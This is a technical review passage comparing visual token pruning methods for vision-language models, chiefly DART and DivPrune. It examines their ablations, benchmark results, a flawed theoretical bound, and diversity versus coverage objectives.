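DART measures similarity only to pivots, so the choice of pivots could strongly affect its results. Wen and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing them on LLaVA-1.5-7B, each time using four image pivots and four text pivots and keeping 128 tokens. The V-norm is computed like the K-norm, but on a token's value instead of its key. The averages cover seven benchmarks.

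| How DART chose the pivots | Average | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest V-norm | 97.2% | 1,825 | 81.6 |
| Highest attention | 96.9% | 1,826 | 81.1 |
| Highest K-norm | 96.8% | 1,840 | 80.1 |
| Lowest K-norm | 96.8% | 1,820 | 80.2 |
| Lowest attention | 96.7% | 1,830 | 81.0 |
| Random | 96.0% | 1,772 | 80.6 |
| Highest V-norm | 94.9% | 1,760 | 76.8 |

Random pivots scored an average of 1.2 points lower than the best choice but still beat SparseVLM, which averaged 93.9% on the same seven benchmarks. (The individual scores for random pivots actually average 96.2%, which would make the gap 1 point.) Pivots with the highest attention beat those with the lowest by only 0.2 points. Wen and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates may matter more than identifying important tokens.

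The ablation is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because image pivots fill only 4 of the 128 places. The experiment shows that these four needn't be important tokens, but all seven versions of DART select the other 124 without an importance score, so comparing them can't show whether such a score would have improved the selection. The choice of pivots also affects the results. The best rule, lowest V-norm, scores 2.3 points higher than the worst, highest V-norm, while the gap between DART's best version and SparseVLM is only 3.3 points.

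DART also gave worse results with only one or two pivots, or with 20 or more. Wen and colleagues argue that very few pivots are too alike to represent the range of tokens in the image, and that with very many, most of the kept tokens are themselves pivots, so DART becomes an importance-based method. The second explanation doesn't fit 20 pivots very well, because they could make up at most 31% of 64 kept tokens. Another possibility is that each pivot contributes too few tokens. If ten of the 20 pivots are image tokens, 54 places remain, or fewer than three per pivot, and these go to the tokens that differ most from that pivot.

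Results also fell when all the pivots came from the image or all from the text. Including text pivots evidently helps, perhaps because they add reference points that differ from any image token. Wen and colleagues say text pivots let the question guide the selection without computing attention between text and image, but the experiment doesn't show that they favour what the user asked about. DART keeps the image tokens *least* similar to a pivot, so a text pivot favours tokens unlike the word it stands for. SparseVLM does roughly the reverse when it keeps the patches that the question words attend to.

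Different pivots lead DART to keep very different tokens. On MME, the sets kept under two of the pivot rules overlapped by less than 50% on average, yet both gave good results. The two rules were probably highest and lowest K-norm, though the paper's wording is unclear. If so, they scored 1,840 and 1,820. An overlap below 50% can still be well above chance, since two random sets of 128 tokens out of 576 would share 22% on average. Even so, because both sets worked well, many of the tokens in either must be replaceable. In the paper's example images, the kept tokens are scattered over the whole picture under every pivot rule, rather than concentrated towards the bottom.

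### The theoretical guarantee

Wen and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds how much pruning can change the model's output. The bound depends on the Hausdorff distance between the full set of tokens, *X*, and the kept set, *R*. When all the kept tokens come from *X*, this is the largest distance from any dropped token to its nearest kept token. *Focus-then-Context* (2026), which uses the same argument for another pruning method, calls this distance the coverage radius.

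The theorem makes two assumptions. No token vector is longer than some number *B*, and the model's output *f* is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant *K* times the Hausdorff distance. Every token that DART drops has a similarity above *ε* to a pivot. From this the proof infers that the dropped token lies within *B*√(2(1 − *ε*)) of that pivot, which gives

‖*f*(*X*) − *f*(*R*)‖ ≤ *K* *B* √(2(1 − *ε*))

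In the beach example with A as the only pivot, all vectors have length 5 and the threshold is 0, so the formula allows a distance of up to 7.1. The ball's token, which DART drops, is 6.0 from A, its nearest kept token. If DART had kept A, C and D, the greatest distance from a dropped token to its nearest kept token would have been 1.4, between the dog's two cheeks. DART thus satisfies the bound but does not come close to minimizing the distance the bound depends on.

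The guarantee also weakens as pruning becomes heavier. To drop more tokens, DART has to lower the thresholds and drop tokens that are less similar to those it keeps. The permitted distance is 0.45*B* at *ε* = 0.9, *B* at 0.5 and 1.41*B* at 0. Any two vectors of length *B* or less are at most 2*B* apart anyway, so the bound is loose at small token budgets, where the choice of tokens matters most.

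Wen and colleagues also do not estimate the Lipschitz constant *K*, which could be very large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the size of its input vectors is limited. With such a limit, the constant for one layer can grow with the square root of the number of tokens, according to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023). A simple bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' constants, and about 30 layers remain after DART removes tokens.

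#### Tokens of unequal length

The proof contains an error in the step from similarity to distance. For a pivot *p* and a dropped token *x*, the squared distance is

‖*p* − *x*‖² = ‖*p*‖² + ‖*x*‖² − 2‖*p*‖‖*x*‖ cos(*p*, *x*)

The proof replaces both lengths with their upper bound, *B*, in all three terms, which subtracts too much in the last term. This step is valid if all tokens have the same length, but the theorem assumes only that none is longer than *B*. For example, two parallel vectors of lengths *B* and 0.1*B* have a cosine similarity of 1, so the formula's bound on their distance can be arbitrarily small, but they are 0.9*B* apart. For any threshold above 0.5, the stated assumptions guarantee only a distance of at most *B*, however similar the directions. The lemma therefore fails for near-duplicates, which are the tokens DART is meant to remove.

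Normalization weakens this objection. Many language models apply RMSNorm before attention, and Castin and colleagues show that this amounts to scaling every vector to length 1 and adjusting the attention matrices to match. Two parallel vectors are then identical in the attention computation. Their original lengths can still matter, however, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalized vector. Adding the same output changes a short vector's direction more than a long one's, so the two may no longer be parallel after a layer or two.

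The step can be repaired by adding an assumption or an extra term. In *CAR*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for a single attention layer, assuming that the vectors have equal lengths. Without that assumption, their bound gains a term proportional to the difference in length between the longest and shortest vectors. They call even the equal-length version loose and say that it can separate a good selection from a bad one but can't rank two that are close.

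#### How often a token occurs

The Lipschitz assumption itself has a more basic problem. The Hausdorff distance doesn't depend on how many copies of a token a set contains, while softmax attention gives every copy its own weight. Suppose an image has nine copies of token *a* and one of token *b*, and the question attends equally to all ten. If the values equal the token vectors, attention returns 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*. Removing the duplicates leaves one *a* and one *b*, which changes the output to 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is zero, so for any finite *K* the assumption wrongly implies that the output stays the same.

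Mathematical studies of attention avoid this by using the Wasserstein distance, which treats the tokens as a distribution and measures how much weight has to move and how far. In the example, 0.4 of the total weight has to move from *a* to *b*. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses this distance partly because it can compare sequences of different lengths, and Castin and colleagues use it for very long sequences. Removing exact duplicates changes the input by this measure, so DART's guarantee no longer follows.

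Other papers have nevertheless adopted the Hausdorff version of the assumption, including *Focus-then-Context* and *IPCV* (2025), which prunes inside the vision encoder. *Why 1 + 1 < 1 in Visual Token Pruning* (2025) adds the distance between image and prompt tokens to its bound, but that bound is still zero when a method removes only exact copies.

*Token Merging* (2022), which predates all of these papers, corrects for the attention lost when duplicates are removed. It merges similar patches in a vision encoder and adds log *s* to the attention score of each merged token, where *s* is the number of patches the token represents. In the example, adding log 9 to the score of *a* multiplies its weight by nine before the softmax divides by the total, which restores the original weights of 0.9 and 0.1. DART does not include this correction.

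How much this matters depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues removed about 90% of the image tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that, in the middle layers, the text's attention to the image fell to between 51% and 64% of its original level, whichever selection rule they used. *Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar loss on LLaVA-1.5, where the attention that the removed image tokens had received shifts to the text tokens. Jiang and colleagues then compared ways of correcting the attention while keeping the same image tokens, which they had chosen with their own selection rule rather than DART.

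| Correction to attention scores | Answering questions | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 26.8 |
| Same increase for every kept token | 78.3 | 66.8 |
| Increase by the number of tokens each one represents | 79.2 | 65.5 |

Only the last correction accounts for how many dropped tokens each kept token represents. On question benchmarks, it scores 0.5 points higher than no correction and 0.9 higher than a uniform increase, so losing repeated tokens does little harm there. This helps explain how DART can do well on such benchmarks even though its theorem doesn't hold. For locating objects, either correction more than doubles accuracy, mainly by restoring the image's total share of attention. Wen and colleagues didn't test DART on this kind of task.

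## How does DivPrune spread out its selection, and what did its experiments show?

DART compares image tokens only with a few pivots, so it can keep two identical tokens. DivPrune compares every image token with every other. Alvar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *DivPrune*, treat pruning as a max-min diversity problem: among all sets of *k* image tokens, find the one whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. DivPrune looks for the set *S* of size *k* that maximizes

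min *d*(*x*, *y*) over all pairs *x*, *y* in *S*, with *d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − cos(*x*, *y*)

The cosine distance *d* runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite vectors. A single pair of near-duplicates brings a set's value close to 0, however varied the other tokens are. The formula uses neither attention scores nor the question, so DivPrune keeps the same tokens from an image whatever the user asks.

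### The procedure

DivPrune normally works on the vectors that leave the projector, before the language model starts:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of image tokens.
2. For each token, find the distance to its nearest neighbour. Keep the token for which this distance is largest.
3. For each remaining token, find the distance to the nearest kept token. Keep the token for which this distance is largest.
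4. Repeat step 3 until the budget is full.

A GPU can do step 1 with a single matrix multiplication.

In the beach example with two identical sand tokens and a budget of three, DivPrune starts with the ball, whose nearest neighbour is 0.72 away. It then adds one of the sand tokens, which is 1.96 from the ball. The other sand token is now at distance 0 from a kept token, so DivPrune picks one of the dog's cheeks last. DART, with the left cheek as its pivot, kept both sand tokens and missed the ball.

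A second example has seven vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 90 and 180 degrees, and a budget of three. The table gives the distances that determine each choice.

| Angle | To nearest neighbour | To 180° | To the nearer of 180° and 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.004 | **2.000** | kept |
| 5° | 0.004 | 1.996 | 0.004 |
| 10° | 0.004 | 1.985 | 0.015 |
| 15° | 0.004 | 1.966 | 0.034 |
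| 20° | 0.004 | 1.940 | 0.060 |
| 90° | 0.658 | 1.000 | **1.000** |
| 180° | **1.000** | kept | kept |

DivPrune picks 180° first, then 0°, then 90°. It therefore keeps only one of the five vectors between 0° and 20°, but both of the isolated vectors. *When 1+1 Backfires* (2026) points out that favoring isolated tokens risks keeping one from an uninformative part of the image simply because it is far from the others.

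DivPrune's algorithm is greedy, although Alvar and colleagues call its result an "exact solution" of the max-min problem. It takes the best token at each step and never revises a choice. In the example above, it finds the best three vectors. But if we add an eighth vector at 170° and reduce the budget to two, it misses the best pair. The vector at 180° now has a close neighbour, so DivPrune starts with 90° and then adds 0° or 180°. This gives a pair at distance 1, while the best pair, 0° and 180°, is at distance 2.

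The problem is NP-hard even when distances satisfy the triangle inequality, according to *Approximation Algorithms For The Euclidean Dispersion Problems* (2021), so no known algorithm solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. *TwinPrune* (2026) correctly equates DivPrune with farthest-point sampling, the usual name for this greedy procedure.

The shortcut seems to reduce the spread only slightly on real images. Wen, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Centering before Pruning*, tried to improve DivPrune's selections by swapping kept tokens for dropped ones, one at a time, and the smallest distance between kept tokens grew by only 2.6%. This search can also miss the best set, so the true shortfall may be larger.

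### What DivPrune does to real image tokens

Real image tokens are much more alike than the vectors in the example. Wen, Lee and Choi measured the tokens that LLaVA-1.5-7B produces for 1,000 photographs. The median angle between two tokens was 72 degrees, only 2.3% of pairs were more than 90 degrees apart, and no pair had a cosine similarity below −0.5. Another 5.3% of pairs were near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

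They then selected 32 tokens per image.

| Selection | Average similarity | Pairs above 0.99 | Pairs below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.37 | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| DivPrune | 0.26 | 0.0% | 6.9% |

A random selection of 32 tokens contains 496 pairs, of which about 26 on average are near-duplicates. DivPrune eliminates nearly all such pairs. The tokens it keeps are still fairly similar, because few tokens in the image are truly different from one another. In practice, the method mostly removes duplicates, as DART aims to do, but it compares the kept tokens with each other.

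### Results on LLaVA models

Alvar and colleagues removed 90.2% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, leaving about 56 of 576 and cutting computation to roughly 15% of the original. They compared DivPrune with FastV at equal computation. They also compared it with PruMerge, which uses attention in the vision encoder to group and merge patches and keeps a different number of tokens for each image. For that comparison, they ran DivPrune again at PruMerge's budget. COCO tests image captioning, and its CIDEr score measures agreement with human-written captions.

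| Benchmark | No pruning | DivPrune | FastV | PruMerge | DivPrune at PruMerge's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 61.96 | 56.85 | 38.73 | 51.30 | 55.25 |
| COCO | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| MMBench | 64.09 | 59.19 | 20.62 | 54.47 | 58.16 |
| POPE | 85.84 | 86.02 | 32.84 | 66.89 | 83.06 |
| ScienceQA | 69.41 | 68.27 | 65.15 | 68.91 | 67.87 |
| TextVQA | 46.08 | 35.97 | 8.21 | 37.70 | 35.00 |

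With DivPrune, the model keeps its full original score on POPE, 92% of it on GQA and 87% on COCO. At the same budget as PruMerge, DivPrune scores higher on ten of the eleven benchmarks in the main comparison, including by 16 points on POPE. It also beats FitPrune, which tunes its pruning plan on sample data, on ten of the eleven. M³, a version of the model retrained to work with few tokens, beats DivPrune on nine of the eleven, including GQA (60.81) and MMBench (65.81).

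DivPrune is weak at reading text in images. Its TextVQA score falls to 78% of the original, and PruMerge does better even though DivPrune's main run probably kept more tokens. One likely reason is that a word fills several neighbouring, similar-looking patches. A rule that avoids similar tokens will keep some of these and drop the rest, so the model receives only fragments of the word. Wen, Lee and Choi show example images in which this happens even with 128 tokens.

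In their own tests, DivPrune scored 54.7 on TextVQA with 64 tokens, 94% of the unpruned score of 58.2. The loss looks much smaller than in the test by Alvar and colleagues because their prompts include text from a character-recognition program. Subtracting the model's no-image score makes the two tests comparable. By that measure, DivPrune keeps 79% of the image's contribution in their test. It keeps about 73% in the test by Alvar and colleagues, if FastV's 8.21 stands in for the missing no-image score.

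The same calculation for GQA and POPE, again with 64 tokens, gives a rough comparison of DivPrune with DART and random selection. The figures come from different test runs, but the unpruned scores match.

| Rule | GQA | POPE | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 60% | 40% |
| DART | 76% | 69% | 77% |
| DivPrune | 83% | 99% | 79% |

DivPrune's advantage over DART is concentrated on POPE, and the two methods are about equal on text.

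For video, Alvar and colleagues tested DivPrune on LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which turns eight frames into 1,152 tokens. With the same share of tokens removed, accuracy fell from 48.1 to 45.9 on ActivityNet, from 38.7 to 37.0 on SeedBench and from 41.8 to 39.8 on EgoSchema, which is about 95% of the original score on each. Prefilling time dropped from 0.330 to 0.161 seconds. FastV prefilled slightly faster, in 0.150 seconds, because it has no distances to compute, but it took 3.63 seconds to produce the whole answer, compared with 3.39 for DivPrune.

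### Why FastV collapses in these tests

FastV's scores in the table are close to those of a model given no image. On GQA, FastV gets 38.73, while LLaVA-1.5-7B with no image gets 37.4. But in the random-selection tests described earlier, FastV kept 78% of the full score with 64 tokens.

The difference comes from how Alvar and colleagues matched the two methods' computation. DivPrune prunes before the language model, while FastV, as they ran it, first sends all 576 image tokens through three layers. Those layers use about 9% of the original computation, and the text tokens need most of what is left under the 15% limit, so FastV could keep only 0.1% of the image tokens after layer 3, which is at most one token. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the limit left room for about 13 tokens, and FastV's COCO score was 0.38 instead of 0.06.

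An ablation in the same paper confirms that the limit is the cause. Alvar and colleagues moved DivPrune to later layers while holding computation at just under 20% of the original, so it had to keep fewer tokens with each layer of delay. (The percentage is higher than before because these benchmarks have longer prompts.) The table gives the average score over MMBench, POPE, ScienceQA and MMMU (a test of university-level knowledge). The token counts are estimated from the paper's formula for computation.

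| Where DivPrune prunes | Image tokens kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the language model | 56 | 62.34 |
| After layer 1 | about 40 | 60.44 |
| After layer 2 | about 20 | 56.99 |
| After layer 3 | 5 at most | 38.60 |

FastV averages 37.65 on the same four benchmarks. When DivPrune prunes at the same depth under a similar limit, it does hardly any better than FastV. Most of the gap in the main results therefore comes from where the two methods prune, and very little of it is evidence that selecting tokens for diversity works better than selecting them by attention.

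The layer ablation shows that processing the full image for a few layers isn't worthwhile when computation is this limited. But the number of tokens changes along with the layer, so the ablation doesn't show that vectors from deeper layers are unsuitable for measuring diversity. DART measures similarity after layer 2 and still keeps 93.7% of the full score with 64 tokens.

A comparison at equal accuracy avoids the problem. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many image tokens each method needs for the model to keep 95% of the answers it originally got right. DivPrune needed 52 and FastV needed 270. So DivPrune does have an advantage over FastV, but Alvar and colleagues' main table greatly overstates it.

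### Diverse, random and similar tokens

The most direct test of diversity changed only the selection rule. DivPrune, random selection and a "min-max" rule each chose the same number of image tokens to pass to the language model. The min-max rule does the opposite of DivPrune. It picks tokens that resemble each other by making the largest distance between them as small as possible.

| Rule | MMBench | MMMU | POPE | ScienceQA | Average |
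|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivPrune | 59.19 | 35.89 | 86.02 | 68.27 | 62.34 |
| Random | 52.66 | 34.56 | 72.78 | 66.63 | 56.66 |
| Similar tokens | 38.57 | 33.11 | 49.26 | 65.20 | 46.53 |

DivPrune beats random selection by 5.7 points. Random selection has no position bias, so DivPrune's success can't come only from avoiding FastV's mistakes. POPE accounts for 58% of that lead and MMBench for another 29%. The selection method makes little difference on MMMU and ScienceQA, where even the worst method scores within five points of the best.

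Differences in the averages also come from relatively few questions. Li, Chen and colleagues pruned tokens at random ten times and counted how often the model still correctly answered questions it had got right before pruning. With 64 tokens left, it answered over 80% of such questions in POPE and MMBench correctly in at least eight of the ten runs. A good selection rule can gain little on those questions, so nearly all of its advantage must come from the rest. TextVQA is a harder test of selection, because the model answered 48% of such questions correctly in three runs or fewer. Alvar and colleagues did not include TextVQA in this ablation.

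The poor result for similar tokens shows that duplication can do great harm. Near-identical tokens fill the budget with repeated information and leave out the rest of the image, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two problems. It also doesn't test an importance score such as [CLS] attention at the same budget, so it shows that diverse selection beats random selection, but not whether it beats selection by importance.

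### Which distance, and between which vectors?

Alvar and colleagues also tried replacing cosine distance with two measures that take vector length into account. The average was 62.34 with cosine distance, 62.22 with straight-line distance and 61.94 with the sum of absolute differences. DivPrune's results therefore don't depend much on which measure is used, or on ignoring vector length, which caused the error in DART's proof.

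All three formulas compare the same vectors, however, and changing the vectors does affect the results. Most angles between image tokens are small because the tokens share a large component. Wen, Lee and Choi removed this component by subtracting the image's average vector from every token, a step called centring. Afterwards, 32% of pairs had a similarity below −0.5, which gave DivPrune far more variety to choose from, but the model's relative score with 32 tokens over GQA, MME, POPE and TextVQA fell from 90.4% to 88.2%.

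Wen, Lee and Choi explain the drop by arguing that the original method has a hidden preference for distinctive tokens. These tokens share little with the rest of the image, so they are far from most other tokens and ordinary DivPrune tends to pick them. They also often show something informative. Centring weakens the preference, because a token that barely differs from the average can then look just as distinct as one that differs a lot. Consistent with this explanation, the tokens that ordinary DivPrune selects receive more total [CLS] attention than those the centred version selects (0.266 against 0.193). When they kept the centring but added an explicit preference for distinctive tokens, the relative score rose to 92.6%. Part of DivPrune's lead over random selection may therefore come from picking individually informative tokens, even though the method has no importance score.

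## Does a diverse set of tokens also cover the image?

Alvar and colleagues argue that making the kept tokens more diverse also makes them represent the original set better. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional map of one image's tokens, on which DivPrune keeps tokens from every cluster and FastV leaves one cluster out. One map isn't enough to establish the claim, because diversity and coverage are different aims. Pruning papers often conflate these aims with each other and with a third, spreading the kept tokens evenly across the picture.

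### One street scene, three selections

Suppose a street photograph is divided into 100 patches. Sky fills 60 and looks nearly the same in all of them. Buildings and road fill 37, and a small sign fills the other three patches, each with different letters. The selection method can keep ten tokens.

A method that maximizes diversity keeps one sky token, since a second would duplicate it. It probably keeps all three sign tokens, because letters look unlike anything else in the scene. It also keeps unusual tokens, such as a patch of glare or the edge of a lamp.

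Semantic coverage depends on how closely each of the 100 original tokens resembles a kept one. One sky token is again enough, and most of the other kept tokens come from the buildings and road, which are large and varied. The sign is more likely to keep a token if coverage is scored by the worst case rather than the average, because its three tokens, if poorly represented, determine the worst case but hardly change an average over 100.

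Selecting for spatial coverage takes about six of the ten tokens from the sky. The sign fills 3% of the picture, so an even spread includes a token from it less than a third of the time.

Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) use a similar scene in *Who Speaks for the Pruned?* to argue for semantic coverage. In their example, one token can represent a whole region of sky, but different pieces of text on a sign each need their own. They concede that coverage works less well for small objects and fine print.

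### Four ways to score a set

In the table, *S* is the set of kept tokens, *s*(*i*, *j*) is the cosine similarity of tokens *i* and *j*, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between them.

| Objective | Formula | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min distance | maximize the minimum of *d*(*i*, *j*) over pairs in *S* | the closest pair of kept tokens |
| k-center radius | minimize, over *S*, the maximum over all tokens *i* of min *d*(*i*, *j*), *j* in *S* | the worst-represented token |
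| Facility location | maximize the sum over all tokens *i* of max *s*(*i*, *j*), *j* in *S* | how well kept tokens represent the average token |
| Determinant | maximize det(*L*), where *L* holds *s*(*i*, *j*) for all *i*, *j* in *S* | the volume that the kept vectors span |

Only the k-center radius and facility location take the dropped tokens into account. The k-center radius is the coverage radius from DART's theorem. DivPrune uses max-min distance. The determinant comes from determinantal point processes, which draw sets at random with probability proportional to det(*L*). CDPruner, the method of *Beyond Attention or Similarity*, looks for a set with a high determinant after multiplying each *s*(*i*, *j*) by the two tokens' relevance to the question.

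The four objectives already give different results for the beach photograph, with the dog's two cheeks, the ball and the sand. Distances here are straight-line distances between vectors scaled to length 1.

| Kept pair | Distance between them | Covering radius | Average similarity to nearest kept token | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheeks | 0.28 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Ball and sand | 1.98 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
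| Right cheek and ball | 1.41 | 1.20 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Max-min distance selects the ball and the sand, the pair that omits the dog. The covering radius is 1.20 for all three pairs, the distance from the farthest token to its nearest representative, so it can't rank them. Facility location and the determinant both prefer a cheek and the ball.

The determinant gives that answer because the sign of the similarity doesn't affect it. For two tokens it equals 1 − cos², as Wen, Lee and Choi point out. The tokens for the ball and the sand point in nearly opposite directions, so they count as just as redundant as the two cheeks.

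So in practice the determinant does little except remove duplicates. When Wen, Lee and Choi used it to select 32 tokens per image from LLaVA-1.5-7B, without considering relevance to a question, it eliminated the near-identical pairs. But the average similarity between the selected tokens was still 0.33, compared with 0.37 for random selection and 0.26 for DivPrune. Only 2.5% of pairs were more than 90 degrees apart, compared with 2.3% for random selection.

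### Why farthest-first selection can't miss by much

DivPrune's greedy procedure, farthest-first selection, keeps the covering radius within a factor of two of the best possible, although it never computes that radius. Suppose it has kept *k* tokens, and the worst-represented token, *x*, is at distance *r* from its nearest kept token. Then *x* and the *k* kept tokens are all at least *r* apart. At every step, *x* was a candidate at distance *r* or more, so any token chosen instead was at least *r* from the tokens already kept.

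Together, *x* and the *k* kept tokens make *k* + 1 tokens. If any other *k* tokens are chosen as representatives, at least two of these *k* + 1 must share one, by the pigeonhole principle. Those two are at least *r* apart, so their representative is at least *r*/2 from one of them. Therefore, no choice of *k* tokens can have a covering radius below *r*/2.

A similar argument bounds the spread. Let *t* be the distance from the last token the procedure adds to the nearest token already kept, which is also the smallest distance between any two tokens in the final set. Just before that last step, every token in the image lies within *t* of one of the *k* − 1 kept tokens. Any set of *k* tokens must therefore include two that lie within *t* of the same kept token, and those two are at most 2*t* apart. So the best possible spread is at most twice the procedure's. Neither bound depends on which token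 the procedure picks first.

Both arguments use the triangle inequality, which cosine distance violates. They hold for the straight-line distance *e* between normalized vectors. Cosine distance equals *e*²/2, so it ranks pairs in the same order as *e*, and the procedure selects the same tokens with either measure. But because *e* is squared, a factor of two in *e* becomes a factor of four in cosine distance.

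The seven vectors from the DivPrune example, at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 90 and 180 degrees, come close to both limits. Farthest-first selection keeps the vectors at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, so the vector at 20 degrees is the worst represented, 20 degrees from the nearest kept vector. Keeping the vector at 10 degrees instead of the one at 0 reduces the largest such angle to 10 degrees. The covering radius of the farthest-first set is 1.99 times the smallest possible in straight-line distance and 3.97 times the smallest possible in cosine distance.

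So a set chosen this way does cover the image, in the weak sense that no token is more than twice as far from its nearest representative as the worst-covered token in the best possible set. If the best set gives every token a representative with a similarity of at least 0.875, the guarantee still allows farthest-first selection to leave a token whose nearest representative has a similarity of only 0.5. For comparison, two random tokens in LLaVA-1.5 have an average similarity of 0.37.

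### Representing the average token

Facility location has a different guarantee, which is that its score is submodular. This means a token never raises the score by more after other tokens have been added to the set than it would have before. For example, once the set contains a sky token, another sky token adds almost nothing to the score.

Li and colleagues prove that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the best score for a weighted version of the objective. At each step, adding all the tokens of the best set that are still missing would close the gap to the best score. There are at most *k* of them, so at least one would close 1/*k* of the gap or more, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap is left, which is never more than 1/*e*. The proof requires nonnegative similarities, so a method has to set negative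 cosines to zero.

For image tokens, 63% is fairly easy to reach. The average similarity between tokens is 0.37, so a single random token already has a score of about 37% of a perfect set's.

On the seven vectors, facility location prefers the middle of the dense region.

| Kept vectors | Smallest distance between them | Covering radius | Facility location score (maximum 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180° | 1.41 | 0.35 | 6.887 |
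| 10°, 90°, 180° | 1.29 | 0.17 | 6.962 |
| 20°, 90°, 180° | 1.15 | 0.35 | 6.887 |

The best set is 10, 90 and 180 degrees, but greedy selection doesn't find it. It starts with 20 degrees, which is slightly closer to the vector at 90 than the rest of the dense region is, then adds 180 and 90. Like DivPrune, it keeps a vector at the edge of the dense region, and it gets the same facility location score. Replacing 20 with 10 at the end would give the best set.

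#### Isolated tokens

The objectives differ most in how they treat isolated tokens, which resemble no others. Farthest-first selection takes a second token from a dense region only after it has taken every token whose distance from the kept set exceeds the region's width. In the seven-vector example, this requires a budget of four. Isolated tokens therefore use up much of the budget when there are about as many of them as places to fill, and matter less when the budget is large. The k-center radius is also sensitive to isolated tokens, because a single unrepresented token can determine it.

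Facility location errs in the other direction. In the street scene, suppose a sign token has a similarity of 0.4 to its nearest kept token. Keeping the sign token adds 0.6 to the score if it doesn't also help represent the other letters. Another building token that raises the similarity of 37 patches by an average of 0.02 adds 0.74. Facility location therefore keeps the building token, whereas farthest-first selection keeps the sign token. If the isolated token shows glare instead of letters, facility location has made the better choice.

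Zhu and colleagues tested a partial remedy for the bias towards large regions, which counts only the 20 largest improvements that each candidate token brings. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens, it raised the TextVQA score from 54.93 to 55.36 and left the POPE score at 85.5. The bias therefore seems to make the model slightly worse at reading text but no worse at judging whether an object is present.

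### When all tokens point the same way

Every objective in the table depends on similarities, and the component that all image tokens share raises them. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have a similarity close to 0. Wen, Lee and Choi cite measurements of average cosine similarity in LLaVA, which was 0.38 among image tokens and 0.04 among text tokens.

Centring removes the shared component, but it can also exaggerate small differences. In an image whose average vector is (10, 0), the tokens (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. After centring, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. A token at (10, −0.01), which barely differs from the average, also has a similarity of −1 to (10, 1) after centring, because cosine similarity ignores length.

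Wen, Lee and Choi compensate for this with the preference for distinctive tokens mentioned in the previous section. They define a token's distinctiveness as the negative of its average similarity to all the others, measured before centring and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At each step, their method multiplies a candidate's distance from the kept set by its distinctiveness. The table gives relative scores over GQA, MME, POPE and TextVQA.

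| Version | DivPrune, LLaVA-1.5, 32 tokens | CDPruner, LLaVA-1.5, 32 tokens | DivPrune, Qwen2.5-VL, 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.4% | 93.7% | 86.1% |
| Centring | 88.2% | 93.6% | 87.0% |
| Distinctiveness | 91.7% | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Both | 92.6% | 94.7% | 92.4% |

Centring hardly affects CDPruner, which is consistent with the determinant being insensitive to sign. Preferring distinctive tokens helps in every column even without centring, so isolated tokens are more often useful than not on these benchmarks. Importance scores don't replace this preference, since the centred version of DivPrune scored only 90.3% on LLaVA-1.5 when it used [CLS] attention instead of distinctiveness.

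In the Qwen2.5-VL column, similarity is measured before the model merges groups of four patches into one token. At that stage the vectors are nearly parallel, with an average similarity of 0.993. After centring, one of the 1,280 dimensions accounts for 98.9% of the remaining variation, so most pairs look either identical or opposite. Wen, Lee and Choi therefore also divide each dimension by its standard deviation. Merging the patches reduces the average similarity to 0.300, and ordinary DivPrune scores 88.6% when it compares the merged tokens, so the fair estimate of the improvement is 3.8 points instead of 6.3.

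Zhu and colleagues apply a different kind of centring to facility location. They subtract each token's average similarity from its similarities, then set negative results to zero. They argue that otherwise all tokens look so alike that the greedy procedure can't separate new ones from duplicates. But the subtraction lowers the score of every possible set by the same amount, so by itself it can't change which set scores highest. Only setting negative results to zero, which excludes below-average matches from the score, can change that. The measured effect is correspondingly small, with TextVQA rising from 54.79 to 55.23.

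### Frame potential

FP-Prune, by Zhao and colleagues, scores a set by its frame potential, the sum of the squared similarities between all its tokens:

FP(*S*) = Σ *s*(*i*, *j*)² over all *i*, *j* in *S*

A lower frame potential means less redundancy. The method starts with all the tokens and repeatedly deletes the one whose removal lowers the frame potential most, until it reaches the budget, so a larger budget takes fewer steps. On LLaVA-NeXT, selecting 30% of the tokens took 13 milliseconds, compared with 64 milliseconds for DivPrune.

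The justification comes from the information formula introduced earlier, ½ log det(*I* + *UU*ᵀ/σ²). Zhao and colleagues prove that with *K* kept tokens, this information is at least

*K*/(2σ²) − FP(*S*)/(4σ⁴)

so lowering the frame potential raises the floor. With tokens as similar as those of LLaVA-1.5, the floor can be meaningless. The 32 tokens that DivPrune keeps have an average similarity of 0.26, which makes their frame potential at least 99. With σ² = 1 the formula then gives a minimum of about −9, and information is never negative anyway. The paper also derives frame potential as an approximation to the redundancy in a set, but this assumes that similarities are close to zero.

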